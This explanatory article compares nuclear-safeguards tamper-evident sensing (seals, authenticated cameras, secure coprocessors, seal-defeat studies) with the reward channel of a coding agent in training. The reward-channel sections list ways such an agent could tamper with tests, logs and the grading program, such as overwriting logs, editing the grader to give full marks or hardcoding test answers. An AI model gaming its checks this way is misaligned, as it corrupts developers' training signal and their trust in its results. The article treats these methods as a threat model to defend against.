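# Tamper-evident and authenticated sensing: from nuclear safeguards to AI reward channels

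## What a measuring channel is and where it can be falsified

Tamper-evident and authenticated sensing is the branch of security engineering that deals with measurements somebody has a reason to falsify. Its tools include seals, cameras in protected housings and cryptographic signatures on sensor data. Much of the practice comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. Artificial intelligence has a similar problem. Developers train AI systems on a numerical score, and a system that can influence how that score is produced may be able to raise it without doing the task.

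### A container left for a year

An inspector measures the plutonium in a steel container, closes the lid, threads a wire through the hasp and joins the ends of the wire inside a small metal seal. Anyone with a pair of cutters can still open the container, but the seal leaves a record that somebody did. A camera on the wall takes a picture every few minutes. The inspector then goes home, possibly for a year. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the standard agreement allows at most one routine inspection a year at a facility that holds and processes no more than five "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by kind and enrichment. Long absences are normal elsewhere too. In 2024 the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,300 sites, roughly two per site.

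When the inspector returns, they have to decide whether anyone opened the container. The inspector hopes to have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that the item has not changed since the last measurement. The evidence comes through a measuring channel, which is everything between an event in the world and the reading someone relies on. The host is the party that controls the place and may want a false reading (here the plant operator, backed by its government). The monitor is the party that relies on the reading. The channel has seven links, and the host needs to corrupt only one, because the later links will pass on a false reading just as they would a true one.

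The scene is whatever the sensor observes, here the container with its lid and walls. The host could cut through the bottom, remove the plutonium and weld the hole shut without touching the seal. It could also place a photograph of the container in front of the camera. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, lists container verification as a problem "still lacking sufficient attention". One reason is that facilities, not the IAEA, choose most storage containers.

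The next part of the channel is the sensor, which is the camera or the wire of the seal. The host could swap the seal for a counterfeit or turn the camera towards an empty corner.

The digitizer converts the sensor's electrical signal into numbers. A radiation detector often sits some distance from its digitizer, and the cable between them carries a raw voltage with no proof of its origin. Someone who splices a signal generator into the cable can therefore feed the digitizer a year of false readings that show nothing unusual. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a system whose designers had left long cable runs of this kind unprotected. The remedy was to retrofit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes, which cost much more than installing them during construction would have.

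Processing covers the software that timestamps and compresses each record and discards images in which nothing moves. GCN (2021), a trade publication on government technology, reported that researchers had obtained login credentials for seismic instruments. The researchers found that an attacker with such credentials could alter the data's satellite time, station name and sampling frequency, and so help a country conceal an underground nuclear test.

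Most people think first of falsification during storage and transmission. The host can delete one night's pictures from the disk, or record an uneventful night and later send that recording in place of the real pictures. The Sandia instructors illustrate the second method with *Ocean's Eleven*, a film in which thieves show casino guards a recording of the vault.

The last link is the judge, the person or program that turns the reading into a verdict. The host can mislead the judge without altering any data. IAEA inspectors compare their own measurement with the amount the operator declares, and they allow for measurement error. An operator who sees the measurement first can adjust the declaration to exploit that error. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) therefore advises the IAEA to withhold shared data until the operator has declared the amount.

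### Why the host owns so much of the channel

The Sandia course illustrates the difficulty in its opening exercise. The class puts an agreed item in a box, and the instructor takes the box home for the night. The students must then propose ways to detect whether anyone has removed, replaced or altered the item by morning, using methods that work while the box is out of their control.

Real monitors are in the same position. According to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron's *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), in most treaty schemes the host makes a declaration about its nuclear items and the monitor verifies it on the host's premises. Those premises exist to make fuel, generate power or store weapons, so measurement is an added burden, and they may contain secrets. In its report on a joint exercise with Norway in verifying warhead dismantlement,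 the UK government (2012) says the host must manage inspectors' access closely, both for national security and because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to spread weapons knowledge. An inspector who follows an agreed route under escort sees what the host has agreed to show.

The host usually supplies the electricity too. The usual solution, according to Richter's survey of safeguards equipment, *Containment and Surveillance*, is to give the sensor unit its own uninterrupted power and enough memory to keep recording through a mains failure.

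The host often owns the instrument too, and Tolk and Zendel explain why. Large automated plants need expensive instruments built into the process areas, and the operator needs much the same measurements to run the plant. Sharing saves money and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation, and safeguards agreements commit the IAEA to avoid unnecessary duplication of the state's own accounting. But the host also learns exactly how well the instrument performs, which makes it easier to defeat. The IAEA tries to limit this risk by keeping shared equipment under seal, so that the operator cannot open it without an inspector present. Operators complain that this shows a lack of trust. Tolk and Zendel reply that, in many cases, the trust operators ask for would let them alter the equipment or the data. They say that where protection is inadequate, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether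 anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment.

### Four cryptographic tools

Engineers protect the later links of the channel largely with four devices, which recur throughout the subject.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A monitor who took home last year's hash can therefore check whether the file has changed since. A hash stored next to the file would give no protection, because a forger could replace both. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses this idea in a "passport" for each warhead, in which a chain of cryptographic commitments prevents either side from rewriting earlier entries.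 The scheme combines an American and a Russian family of hash functions, partly for political reasons.

A message authentication code is a short tag that a sensor computes from its data and a secret key. The monitor holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two differ. But the monitor could also use the key to tag false data, so a host accused of cheating can claim that the monitor forged the evidence.

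A digital signature removes that objection by using two keys. The sensor signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to produce one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key methods for treaties with many parties, but these methods need more computing power than shared-key methods, according to Sandia's course.

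A nonce is a fresh random number that the monitor sends with each request. The sensor includes it in the answer before signing, so an old answer carries the wrong number even if its signature is genuine. Sensors that record without a request use timestamps or counters for a similar purpose.

Together these give what safeguards engineers call data authentication, the assurance that data came from a given sensor, in the right period, unaltered. The security of the systems that handle the data after signing then matters much less. Tolk and colleagues mention an installation where the signed data travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers. The host can still delete the data, but it cannot substitute other data without detection.

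Cryptography does not protect against falsification that happens before the data are signed. If someone puts a photograph in front of a camera, the camera will sign the resulting image. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a Sandia paper on producing data that a host and a monitor can both believe despite distrusting each other, claims "a complete technical solution" to the problem of trustworthy verification. But it assumes that a suitable measuring system already exists and that deception can enter only through the data. The monitor needs other ways to check the scene and the sensor, so Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates confidence in the equipment from confidence in the data.

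### The reward channel of a coding agent

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The people who set this up have a goal, such as software that works, but they can rarely measure it directly. They therefore reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as the number of tests the software passes. The gap between the goal and the proxy is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

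Suppose the agent is a language model learning to repair software. It receives a repository (the folder holding a project's files) and a description of a fault, then edits the files. Tests run the code and write their results to a log, and a grading program converts the log into a reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This path is the agent's reward channel. It has the same links as the inspector's channel, except that storage comes before most of the processing.

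| Link | Container in a store | Coding agent in training | One way to falsify it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Container, lid and walls | State of the repository | Write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers |
| Sensor | Camera, seal wire | Test run | Replace the testing tool with one that runs nothing |
| Digitizer | Circuit that turns signals into numbers | Conversion of each result into "pass" or "fail" | Make the run end early with the code for success |
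| Storage | Disk or memory card | Log | Overwrite the log with a clean one |
| Processing | Software that stamps and filters pictures | Grading program | Edit it to give full marks to any log |
| Transmission | Network to headquarters | Delivery of the reward number | Change the number on its way to the training program |
| Judge | Inspector | Weight update | Have the reward credited to a different attempt |

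The agent is in a position similar to a host state's, because it works in the repository being measured. It has less control over the channel than a state does, though, because the developer owns the machines and can move the grading program to a computer the agent cannot reach. The test run is harder to isolate, since testing the agent's code requires running it, and code that runs alongside the tests may be able to interfere with them.

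The judge also differs, because a reward channel feeds a weight update instead of an inspector. An update on a false reward makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever produced that reward, so an error in this channel tends to grow, whereas an inspector who accepts a false reading has made one mistake.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ways an agent can corrupt this channel into two. Without the time steps, their model of the reward an agent observes comes to

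reward = R(O; Θᴿ), where O = O(S; Θᴼ).

S is the state of the world, and O is the information about it that reaches the reward function R. The parameters Θᴼ describe how the state becomes information, and Θᴿ describe how the information becomes a number.

Reward-function tampering is improper influence on Θᴿ, the program that computes the reward. For example, a coding agent might find the grading program in a folder it can write to and change the last line to return full marks. The definition also covers interference with the human feedback that developers use to train or correct a reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' toy world, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and leave rocks out, but one floor tile switches the reward for rocks from minus one to plus one. An agent that simply maximises reward sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to plus one and collects everything.

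In reward-input tampering, the agent falsifies the information the program receives without changing the program, pushing Θᴼ outside the range the designers intended. The coding agent writes a log that lists forty passed tests when none of them ran, and the grading program then works as designed, but on false information. In the toy version, the agent tapes small pictures of diamonds over its camera lens and walks to the goal area.

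The boundaries between these categories depend on what the designers intended. Deleting a failing test is function tampering if the developers regard the tests as part of the reward function, and input tampering if they regard them as part of the repository being observed. Code that recognises the test inputs is closer to what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, because the tests ran and the log is accurate, but the reward function gives a high reward to a state its designers never meant to reward.

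The distinction matters for defence. A reward function is a program, so a developer can hash it, keep it on another machine and try it on any input. The process that turns the world into a log or a picture takes the world itself as its input, so it is much harder to query, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The same division limits digital signatures. Everitt and colleagues propose designing agents that gain nothing by tampering, which is a separate approach from guarding the channel.

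### What a defender has to settle first

The IAEA assumes that the adversary for safeguards equipment is the operator, backed by the host state. Tolk and Zendel assume this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, can make exact counterfeits of the enclosures, and may know unpublished flaws in the operating system. A coding agent need not be malicious to be an adversary. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event when it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Tampering can meet both conditions, whatever one thinks of the agent's intentions.

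In nuclear safeguards, the host can touch everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including the signal cables and the surroundings of the sample, where it may add shielding or a radioactive source. The equivalent for a coding agent is every file, process and network connection open to the agent or to any code it writes.

The defender must then decide what counts as success for the attacker. A host succeeds if the monitor accepts a forged picture, but it may not need to go that far. If it can work out how much movement triggers the camera, it can stay below that threshold. If it can see the data as they arrive, it knows when a seal has failed and can act while the seal is not working. In training, a method of tampering that works once in a thousand attempts may be enough, because the reward for that success makes the model more likely to try it again.

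A broken seal doesn't show whether someone tampered with it or damaged it by accident. Tolk and colleagues want every safeguards system to have a plan, written in advance, for re-establishing that its data are authentic after a possible compromise. They add that without authentication, a data error can put an honest operator under suspicion. A developer who finds a forged log can discard the reward from that attempt, but if earlier forgeries went unnoticed, their rewards have already changed the model's weights, and the developer has to decide how far to roll back training.

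## Choosing between tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responsive protection

An inspector learns of a broken seal only at the next visit. That may be soon enough for a container of plutonium, but a surveillance camera is harder to protect this way because it holds the private key that signs its pictures. Someone who copies the key can forge pictures until the next visit.

Tamper-evident protection leaves a trace of interference, tamper-resistant protection makes interference slow or difficult, and tamper-responsive protection senses interference and acts on it, usually by erasing secret keys. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) notes that designers often combine these techniques.

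### Materials that cannot be restored

A host can cut through a container's wall without touching the seal, so *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews enclosures whose walls show the damage. Anodized aluminium has an oxide layer with a different texture from the metal beneath, so a cut exposes the bare metal. Ceramic and tempered glass shatter into fragments that are hard to reassemble. Some seal bodies contain particles of hematite, an iron oxide, and drilling disturbs their pattern. If the host owns the container, the monitor may not be allowed to coat or alter it. An eddy-current instrument can help detect tampering in that case, because cutting, drilling, plugging or rewelding a metal wall changes its electrical and magnetic signature.

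Many of these materials need no power and can be cheap. But they work only if someone inspects them carefully. Ordinary work in a plant scratches and dents surfaces, and an inspector may not be able to see the back or underside of a fixed container. Drimer and colleagues add that seals are worth very little if the people checking them are untrained.

Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, are more pessimistic. They fear that a device that someone has opened, modified and reassembled "may appear perfect enough to fool even trained analysts". They also doubt that anyone suitable will inspect it. The user of a commercial device may be the attacker, and the manufacturer, who has the skill to inspect it, may not want to be liable for passing a compromised device.

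### Hardened enclosures

Tamper-resistant designs use locks, metal barriers and screws with unusual heads. Engineers also encase circuits ("potting") in an opaque solid that is hard to cut, drill or dissolve but carries heat away from the components.

All of these measures delay an attacker, and how much the delay is worth depends on how long the attacker has. A customer at a shop counter has perhaps a minute with a payment terminal, while a host state may have a year with a safeguards camera. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, gives the main aim of security design as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A defender can estimate that gain for a stolen bank card, but hardly for a concealed weapons programme.

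### A device that erases its own keys

In a tamper-responsive device, sensors and a circuit detect tampering in place of an inspector. The IBM 4758, which went on sale in 1997, is a secure coprocessor, a small computer on a plug-in card that is meant to run its software correctly and keep its keys secret even if the owner of the surrounding machine attacks it.

IBM's engineers wrapped the circuit board in flexible sheets that carry several layers of fine conductors. They folded the sheets like gift wrap, brought the only cable out between the folds to leave no opening, and then potted the whole package. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the potting material, so it is nearly impossible to get through the potting without disturbing them. A monitoring circuit detects breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, and runs on a battery when the card has no other power.

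The IBM 4758 keeps its secrets in 8.5 kilobytes of battery-backed memory. When its circuit detects tampering, it connects the memory's power line to ground, which wipes the contents, and isolates the data lines so that they cannot keep the memory powered. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) explains that this happens without software because software would be too slow and unreliable.

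An attacker might try to prevent the erasure by making the battery-backed memory very cold, which can let it retain data without power, or by exposing it to ionizing radiation, which has a similar effect. The card therefore erases its keys as soon as it detects either. Flash memory, which holds programs and larger amounts of data, can't be protected this way because no responding circuit is guaranteed enough power to erase it. Software must instead encrypt any secret it stores in flash and keep the encryption key in the battery-backed memory.

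The erased secrets include the key that identifies the card. Each 4758 generates its own key pair in the factory, where a certification authority signs a certificate for the public key. A card that has lost its private key may still run its programs, but it can't prove it is a genuine, unopened device. The cards share no secrets, so breaking one does not expose the others. Smith and Weingart had not managed to defeat their own design when they wrote, but they concede that "no provable tamper-proof system exists".

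### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

NIST's FIPS 140-3 standard assigns security levels to cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. It takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) and *Physical Security* (2024), a primer from the chip maker AMD, summarise what each level requires of the hardware.

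Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering over the circuit. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or coating and protection against probes pushed through the module's openings. The module must also erase unprotected keys immediately if someone tampers with a cover or door, and any seals must be individually identifiable so an attacker cannot replace one with another from the same batch. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure and adds protection against deliberately induced faults.

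The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most to a monitor whose device stays with the host. A Level 3 module has a strong enclosure, but the standard does not require a sensor to detect an attacker cutting through its wall. The 4758 has its mesh on every side. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that it earned the world's first Level 4 certificate, under the original version of the standard.

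NIST warns that conformance does not guarantee that a module is secure. The grade also applies only to what is inside the module's boundary. If a camera contained a Level 4 signing chip, the chip's certificate would not cover the lens or the wires that carry the picture to the chip.

### The three compared

| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-resistant | Tamper-responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The attacker cannot repair or copy the material well enough to deceive the person checking it | The attacker lacks the time, tools or money to get through | The sensors cover every way in, the battery lasts, and erasure finishes before the attacker reaches the memory |
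| What it costs | Often little per item, plus inspectors' time and travel | Stronger materials, trapped heat and difficult repairs | Usually the most: sensors, battery, trapped heat and careful shipping |
| Who must look, and when | A trained person, while there is still time to act | Somebody, before the barrier gives way | Nobody during the attack, but someone must later notice the dead unit and replace it |
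| What is lost when it triggers | Confidence in the item until someone measures it again | Nothing, because it has no trigger | The keys, and with them the unit's ability to sign data |

Some devices don't fit neatly into one category. An active electronic seal has a battery and records the time of each opening, but it doesn't prevent tampering, and somebody still has to read the record. Sandia National Laboratories gives battery lives of 18 months to about five years for such seals.

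The IAEA's newer surveillance camera combines tamper-evident and tamper-responsive protection. According to Smartt and Gastelum, it has an anodized aluminium housing with optical fibres in the walls. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) adds that the housing is designed to destroy the camera's cryptographic keys in response to tampering.

### Certified payment terminals

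Even good protection achieves little if it is in the wrong place. Drimer and colleagues examined two widely used British card terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening of the case, a circuit-board layer that detected drilling from the rear, and a potted processor wrapped in its own sensor mesh. The Dione had welded plastic joints and a keypad potted together with its processor. These measures mostly worked as intended and protected the terminals' stored cryptographic keys fairly well.

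The customer's card details and PIN, however, travelled unencrypted between the terminal and the chip on the card. With both, a thief could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash. The Ingenico's tamper protection did not cover a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. A bent paperclip pushed through a hole in that compartment could reach the data line without leaving an external mark. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. They repeated the Ingenico attack for the BBC in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

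No single component explains the failure. The banks had issued cheaper cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, saving perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts. The PIN therefore crossed the data line unencrypted and the line needed protection, but apparently nobody told the engineers who laid out the circuit board. An industry insider told the researchers that individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that their designers had no guidance on how each module fitted into the whole. The core specifications and test documents came to more than 2,800 pages, but no single document described the security architecture.

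A certificate for a part shows at most that the part meets its specification, not that the specification covers what the rest of the system needs. Drimer and colleagues propose a public document of a few pages that lists each asset, every boundary it crosses and the protection it needs at each crossing.

Visa's rules offered four ways to pass, one of which was that planting a PIN-stealing bug should cost over $25,000. Drimer and colleagues say neither terminal met any of the four, so neither should have been certified. They blame a system in which manufacturers choose and pay the testing laboratory. They also doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements, because a thin circuit slipped into the card slot might read the data there, though they had not built such a circuit. APACS, the banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective. It argued that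 tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It did not publish the evaluation reports, so outsiders could not check how the laboratory had reached its conclusions.

### What false alarms cost

Even well-placed protection sometimes triggers for no reason, and the cost depends on the kind. Suppose a monitor checks 20,000 seals a year, roughly the scale of the IAEA's metal seals, of which Sandia National Laboratories says the agency used about 18,000 annually. The other figures here are invented. Two of the seals were truly opened, inspectors notice 90% of openings, and 0.5% of intact seals look suspicious because of wear or careless handling. The expected numbers are

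true alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms = 19,998 × 0.005 ≈ 100

P(opened, given that it looks suspicious) = 1.8 / (1.8 + 100) ≈ 1.8%.

A monitor who accused the host after every alarm would be wrong about 98% of the time. Better detection hardly helps, since detecting every opening would raise the share of true alarms only to 2%. Reducing false alarms helps more, and a second examination is one way to do that. If a laboratory test of the flagged seals clears 99% of the intact ones and still catches 95% of the opened ones, about one false alarm and 1.7 true ones remain. The test must look for something different from the first examination, because a second check for dents would again flag a seal dented by a forklift.

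The calculation also treats the 90% detection rate as fixed. A capable host will choose the method inspectors are worst at noticing, so the detection rate against that host may be much lower than in a trial.

Suppose a monitor has 5,000 key-erasing modules and 0.2% of them trigger falsely each year. It would lose 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 good units a year. That number is smaller, but a second examination can't restore the keys. Smith and Weingart expect such losses because a device has to respond before it is clear whether an attack will succeed. Cold storage or a botched battery change will trigger the 4758, and its tamper response is already active when it leaves the factory.

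Reviving an erased card is risky because a well-funded attacker can see everything that remains inside it and could build a modified card that passes for the original. IBM's designers worked out a way to revive a card and record the revival in its new certificate, but the product team decided not to offer it.

In a safeguards camera, an erased key also leaves a gap in the record. If inspectors visit once a year and failures are spread evenly through the year, each one means losing an average of six months of authenticated pictures, unless the camera can report it. A host who wants such a gap could deliberately chill the camera to trigger the erasure, then claim that the heating failed.

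### Which to choose

Tamper evidence is sufficient where someone will look in time and can act on what they find. A sealed container of plutonium usually meets both conditions, because an inspector who doubts the seal can measure the plutonium again. A circuit that erases secret keys when it detects tampering has no equivalent for plutonium. At a payment terminal, neither condition holds for the shopper, who cannot inspect the wiring or take back a PIN once a thief has it.

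Tamper-responsive protection is needed when an attacker could steal a secret before anyone inspects the device. If only a seal protects the key that a camera uses to sign its pictures, an inspector who finds the seal broken must distrust every picture since the last visit, and one who misses the damage will accept forgeries. If the camera erases the key during the attack, the pictures it signed earlier can still be trusted and nobody can use the key to sign forgeries.

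An inspector may have a year to detect tampering with a container, but a developer may have only minutes to detect tampering by a coding agent in training. Hashes of the test logs are a form of tamper evidence, but they prevent harm only if the developer compares them before each weight update.

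## Applying a seal and checking it

An inspector who returns to a sealed container needs to know whether the seal is the one they left and whether anyone has opened the container since. Engineers call these properties identity and integrity. The inspector has to check the first because the host could cut the seal off and fit another from the same batch, and the second because the host could slip the genuine seal off and put it back later.

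Applying a seal and checking it both depend on how people handle the seal as well as on how it is made. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, spent years breaking seals for government agencies and companies. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) uses the term "use protocol" for everything people do with a seal from purchase to disposal, including what they do unofficially. It covers shipping, storage, fitting, inspection, record keeping, training and the response to a suspicious seal.

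### The life of a metal cap seal

The IAEA has used its metal cap seal, a coin-sized copper and brass capsule, since the 1960s. Staff number each seal and scratch a random pattern by hand on its inner surfaces. According to the IAEA, they record these markings before issuing the seal to an inspector.

At the facility, the inspector loops the wire through the hasp and brings both ends into the base of the seal. The inspector then snaps the cap onto the base, which closes the loop and hides the scratches. The inspector must also log which seal went on which container, and when. Without that log, a genuine seal proves little, because the host could have moved it from another container.

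At a later visit the inspector examines the container and the wire. If both look sound, the inspector cuts the wire and, as the IAEA describes, takes the cap, base and wire back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open the seal and compare the scratches with the record. This check is thorough but slow, and the result arrives after the inspector has left the site. The check also destroys the seal, so a container that stays under safeguards needs a new one.

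Unused seals need guarding as carefully as fitted ones. Someone with access to the stock can weaken a seal and exploit the weakness months later, or take parts for a counterfeit. Used seals can also supply parts, so the protocol should cover their disposal. It should also protect the records, since anyone who can replace the reference picture on file can substitute one that matches a counterfeit.

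### Seals that an inspector can check on site

The IAEA began replacing the cap seal in 2023 with the field verifiable passive seal ("passive" means it needs no power). *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agency had to balance security against cost and ease of use, and that the old seal had become part of safeguards culture. The new seal had about 40 published requirements. One, quoted in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), was that the wire must not pull out of the seal under a constant load of up to 30 kilograms.

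The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and an inspector can fit it without tools. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. At the next visit, the inspector checks the seal with a handheld reader and reference photographs, without sending it to Vienna. The IAEA says the reader also automatically records who attached and checked each seal, where and when, information that staff previously had to manage by hand. The reader now needs protection too, because an inspector who trusts a doctored reader will accept a false seal.

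Fibre-optic loop seals use a bundle of optical fibres in place of the wire. In the IAEA's Cobra seal, closing the body drives a blade into the bundle and severs some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the loop then makes a pattern of bright and dark spots. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a second photograph taken at the next visit, to check both that the seal is the same one and that the loop is intact. Anyone who cut the loop would have to rejoin the fibres precisely enough to reproduce the pattern.

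An electronic seal logs openings by repeatedly sending light through its loop and recording the time whenever the light stops or returns. The IAEA's long-serving model, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, suits places that the operator must open between inspections, because the inspector can compare the log with the operator's declared openings. Its replacement is the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, whose name presumably refers to asymmetric, or public-key, cryptography. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the new model was in use at eight facilities in four states and engineers had finished designing a wireless version.

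The agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021, 25,600 in 2022 and 26,000 in 2023. Most of those verified in 2021, more than 17,000, were passive seals, which record nothing until somebody examines them.

### A seal that bruises

Small holes are easy to miss on a scratched metal surface, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have built a prototype seal whose whole body changes colour when someone pierces it. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a transparent, airtight disc, 30 mm across, that holds chopped, coloured beads soaked in L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that reacts with oxygen to form a dark, melanin-like substance. The random arrangement of coloured pieces identifies each seal. If air gets in, the beads permanently turn black.

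The wire passes through soft plugs into a catch that works like a cable tie. Pulling the wire back hard enough collapses a small cone inside the disc and lets air in. When the researchers drilled a 1/16-inch hole in a seal, the contents turned black within an hour or two.

Keeping air out of a seal body with a wire through it proved difficult. Of 83 seals made for testing, one darkened when it left the air-free workshop and four more when the researchers inserted the wire. Every design with plugs also darkened over time, and after three or four months at room temperature some seals were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. White (2024) reports, in slides on the same project, about 20 false positives after 128 days in a trial of 70 seals. The team blames the 3D-printed plug material, which dries out and turns brittle, and plans to try commercial rubber. With an error rate near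 that, the false alarms calculated in the previous section would far outnumber any real ones, so the Puck is not yet suitable for a container left for a year.

### How Los Alamos defeated every seal it studied

Only an attack will show whether a seal reveals what its designers intended. Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team included physicists, mechanical technicians, students, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairman. Its members first learned how people actually used a seal by talking to junior staff as well as managers. They then handled the seal, brainstormed attacks without criticising any idea, and tried the promising ones.

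*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reports on 94 seals, some commercial and some developed by the US government, most in widespread use. The seals were not a random sample. Twenty-eight were adhesive tapes and 18 were metal cable seals, while only three were electronic and two were passive fibre-optic seals. The team defeated all 94, meaning that it reached what each seal protected without leaving evidence that the inspection protocol for that seal would detect.

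By 2006 the set had grown to 244 seals. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that more than half were in use for critical applications and that about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, which would be about 46 designs. The team defeated all 244 too, and *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) gives the times and costs.

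| | 94 seals (1996) | 244 seals (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
| Attacks counted in the averages below | All 132 | The fastest on each seal |
| Mean time | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | Not given | 43 seconds |
| Range of times | 3 seconds to 125 minutes | Not given |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $78 |
| Median cost of tools and supplies | Not given | $5 |
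| Time to devise the attack | Not given | Mean 2.3 hours, median 12 minutes |

The later mean time covers only the fastest attack on each seal, so the fall in the mean does not show that seals got worse. Both figures are for a well-practised person working alone, and the later one counts only time spent at the container. Practising an attack could take much longer than devising it. Some of the early attacks needed the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not. One person could carry everything needed for any of them. For the larger set, the median cost of repeating an attack on a second seal of the same design was nine cents.

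A seal's price was a poor predictor of how long it took to defeat. Prices in the larger set varied by a factor of 10,000, but an extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. The correlation between the two was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in a linear fit. Electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones. Johnston and colleagues say they had not yet found a seal that required a high-tech attack, even among those used in nuclear applications. These summaries don't name products, so they don't show how any particular IAEA seal performed.

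Johnston's team identified at least 105 ways to attack a seal, most of which fall into ten classes. Fewer than half of these classes involve opening or replacing the seal while it is on the container.

| Stage | Class of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Backdoor | Plants a defect during design, manufacture, shipping or storage |
| Before use | Replicating | Gets a duplicate made at the factory, for example by bribery or burglary |
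| Fitting | Sabotaging the sealing | Arranges for the wrong seal, or for a door left unclosed |
| In place | Picking | Opens the seal without damaging it |
| In place | Unsealing | Opens the seal, then repairs or hides the damage |
| In place | Counterfeiting | Substitutes a copy made outside the factory |
| In place | Electronic | Interferes with an electronic seal's sensor, power or stored alarm |
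| Inspection | Reader | Alters or deceives the device that checks the seal |
| Records | Seal data | Changes a serial number or an inspection report |
| Any | Failure mode | Provokes or waits for a mistake by the staff, then exploits it |

A counterfeit seal usually has to match only the original's outward appearance, and perhaps its apparent behaviour. This is a good argument for the hidden scratches inside the IAEA's cap seal, because a copy that fools someone looking at the outside will still fail when staff open it in Vienna.

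### Whether the attacks would work in the field

A seal is easier to attack on a laboratory bench than at a guarded site. The Los Alamos attackers had practised, and no guard or camera was watching them. They also usually did not have to get an attacked seal past an inspector who did not know which seals to suspect. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, admit that sponsors would rarely pay for such blind tests and were content with a demonstration. So the people who judged a seal "defeated" were often those whose job was to find defeats.

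Other differences favour the inspector in a test. Managers tend to send their best inspectors, who know that a test is under way and look harder than usual. They can also freely reject any doubtful seal, whereas a false accusation in the field can have serious consequences. An attack that succeeds under those conditions should do at least as well against an ordinary inspector during a routine check.

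Johnston argues that realism matters little for an attack that is simple, quick and cheap, but a great deal for one that needs skill, money or time. This is persuasive for the typical result. If an attack takes 43 seconds and five dollars' worth of tools, field conditions would have to make it many times harder before it became impractical. Slow attacks, such as the one that took 125 minutes, might not work in the field. Johnston and Garcia also defend their generous supply of practice samples by saying that most manufacturers give seals away. This defence is weaker for IAEA seals because the agency controls its own stock, although a host state has the fitted seals on its premises for months.

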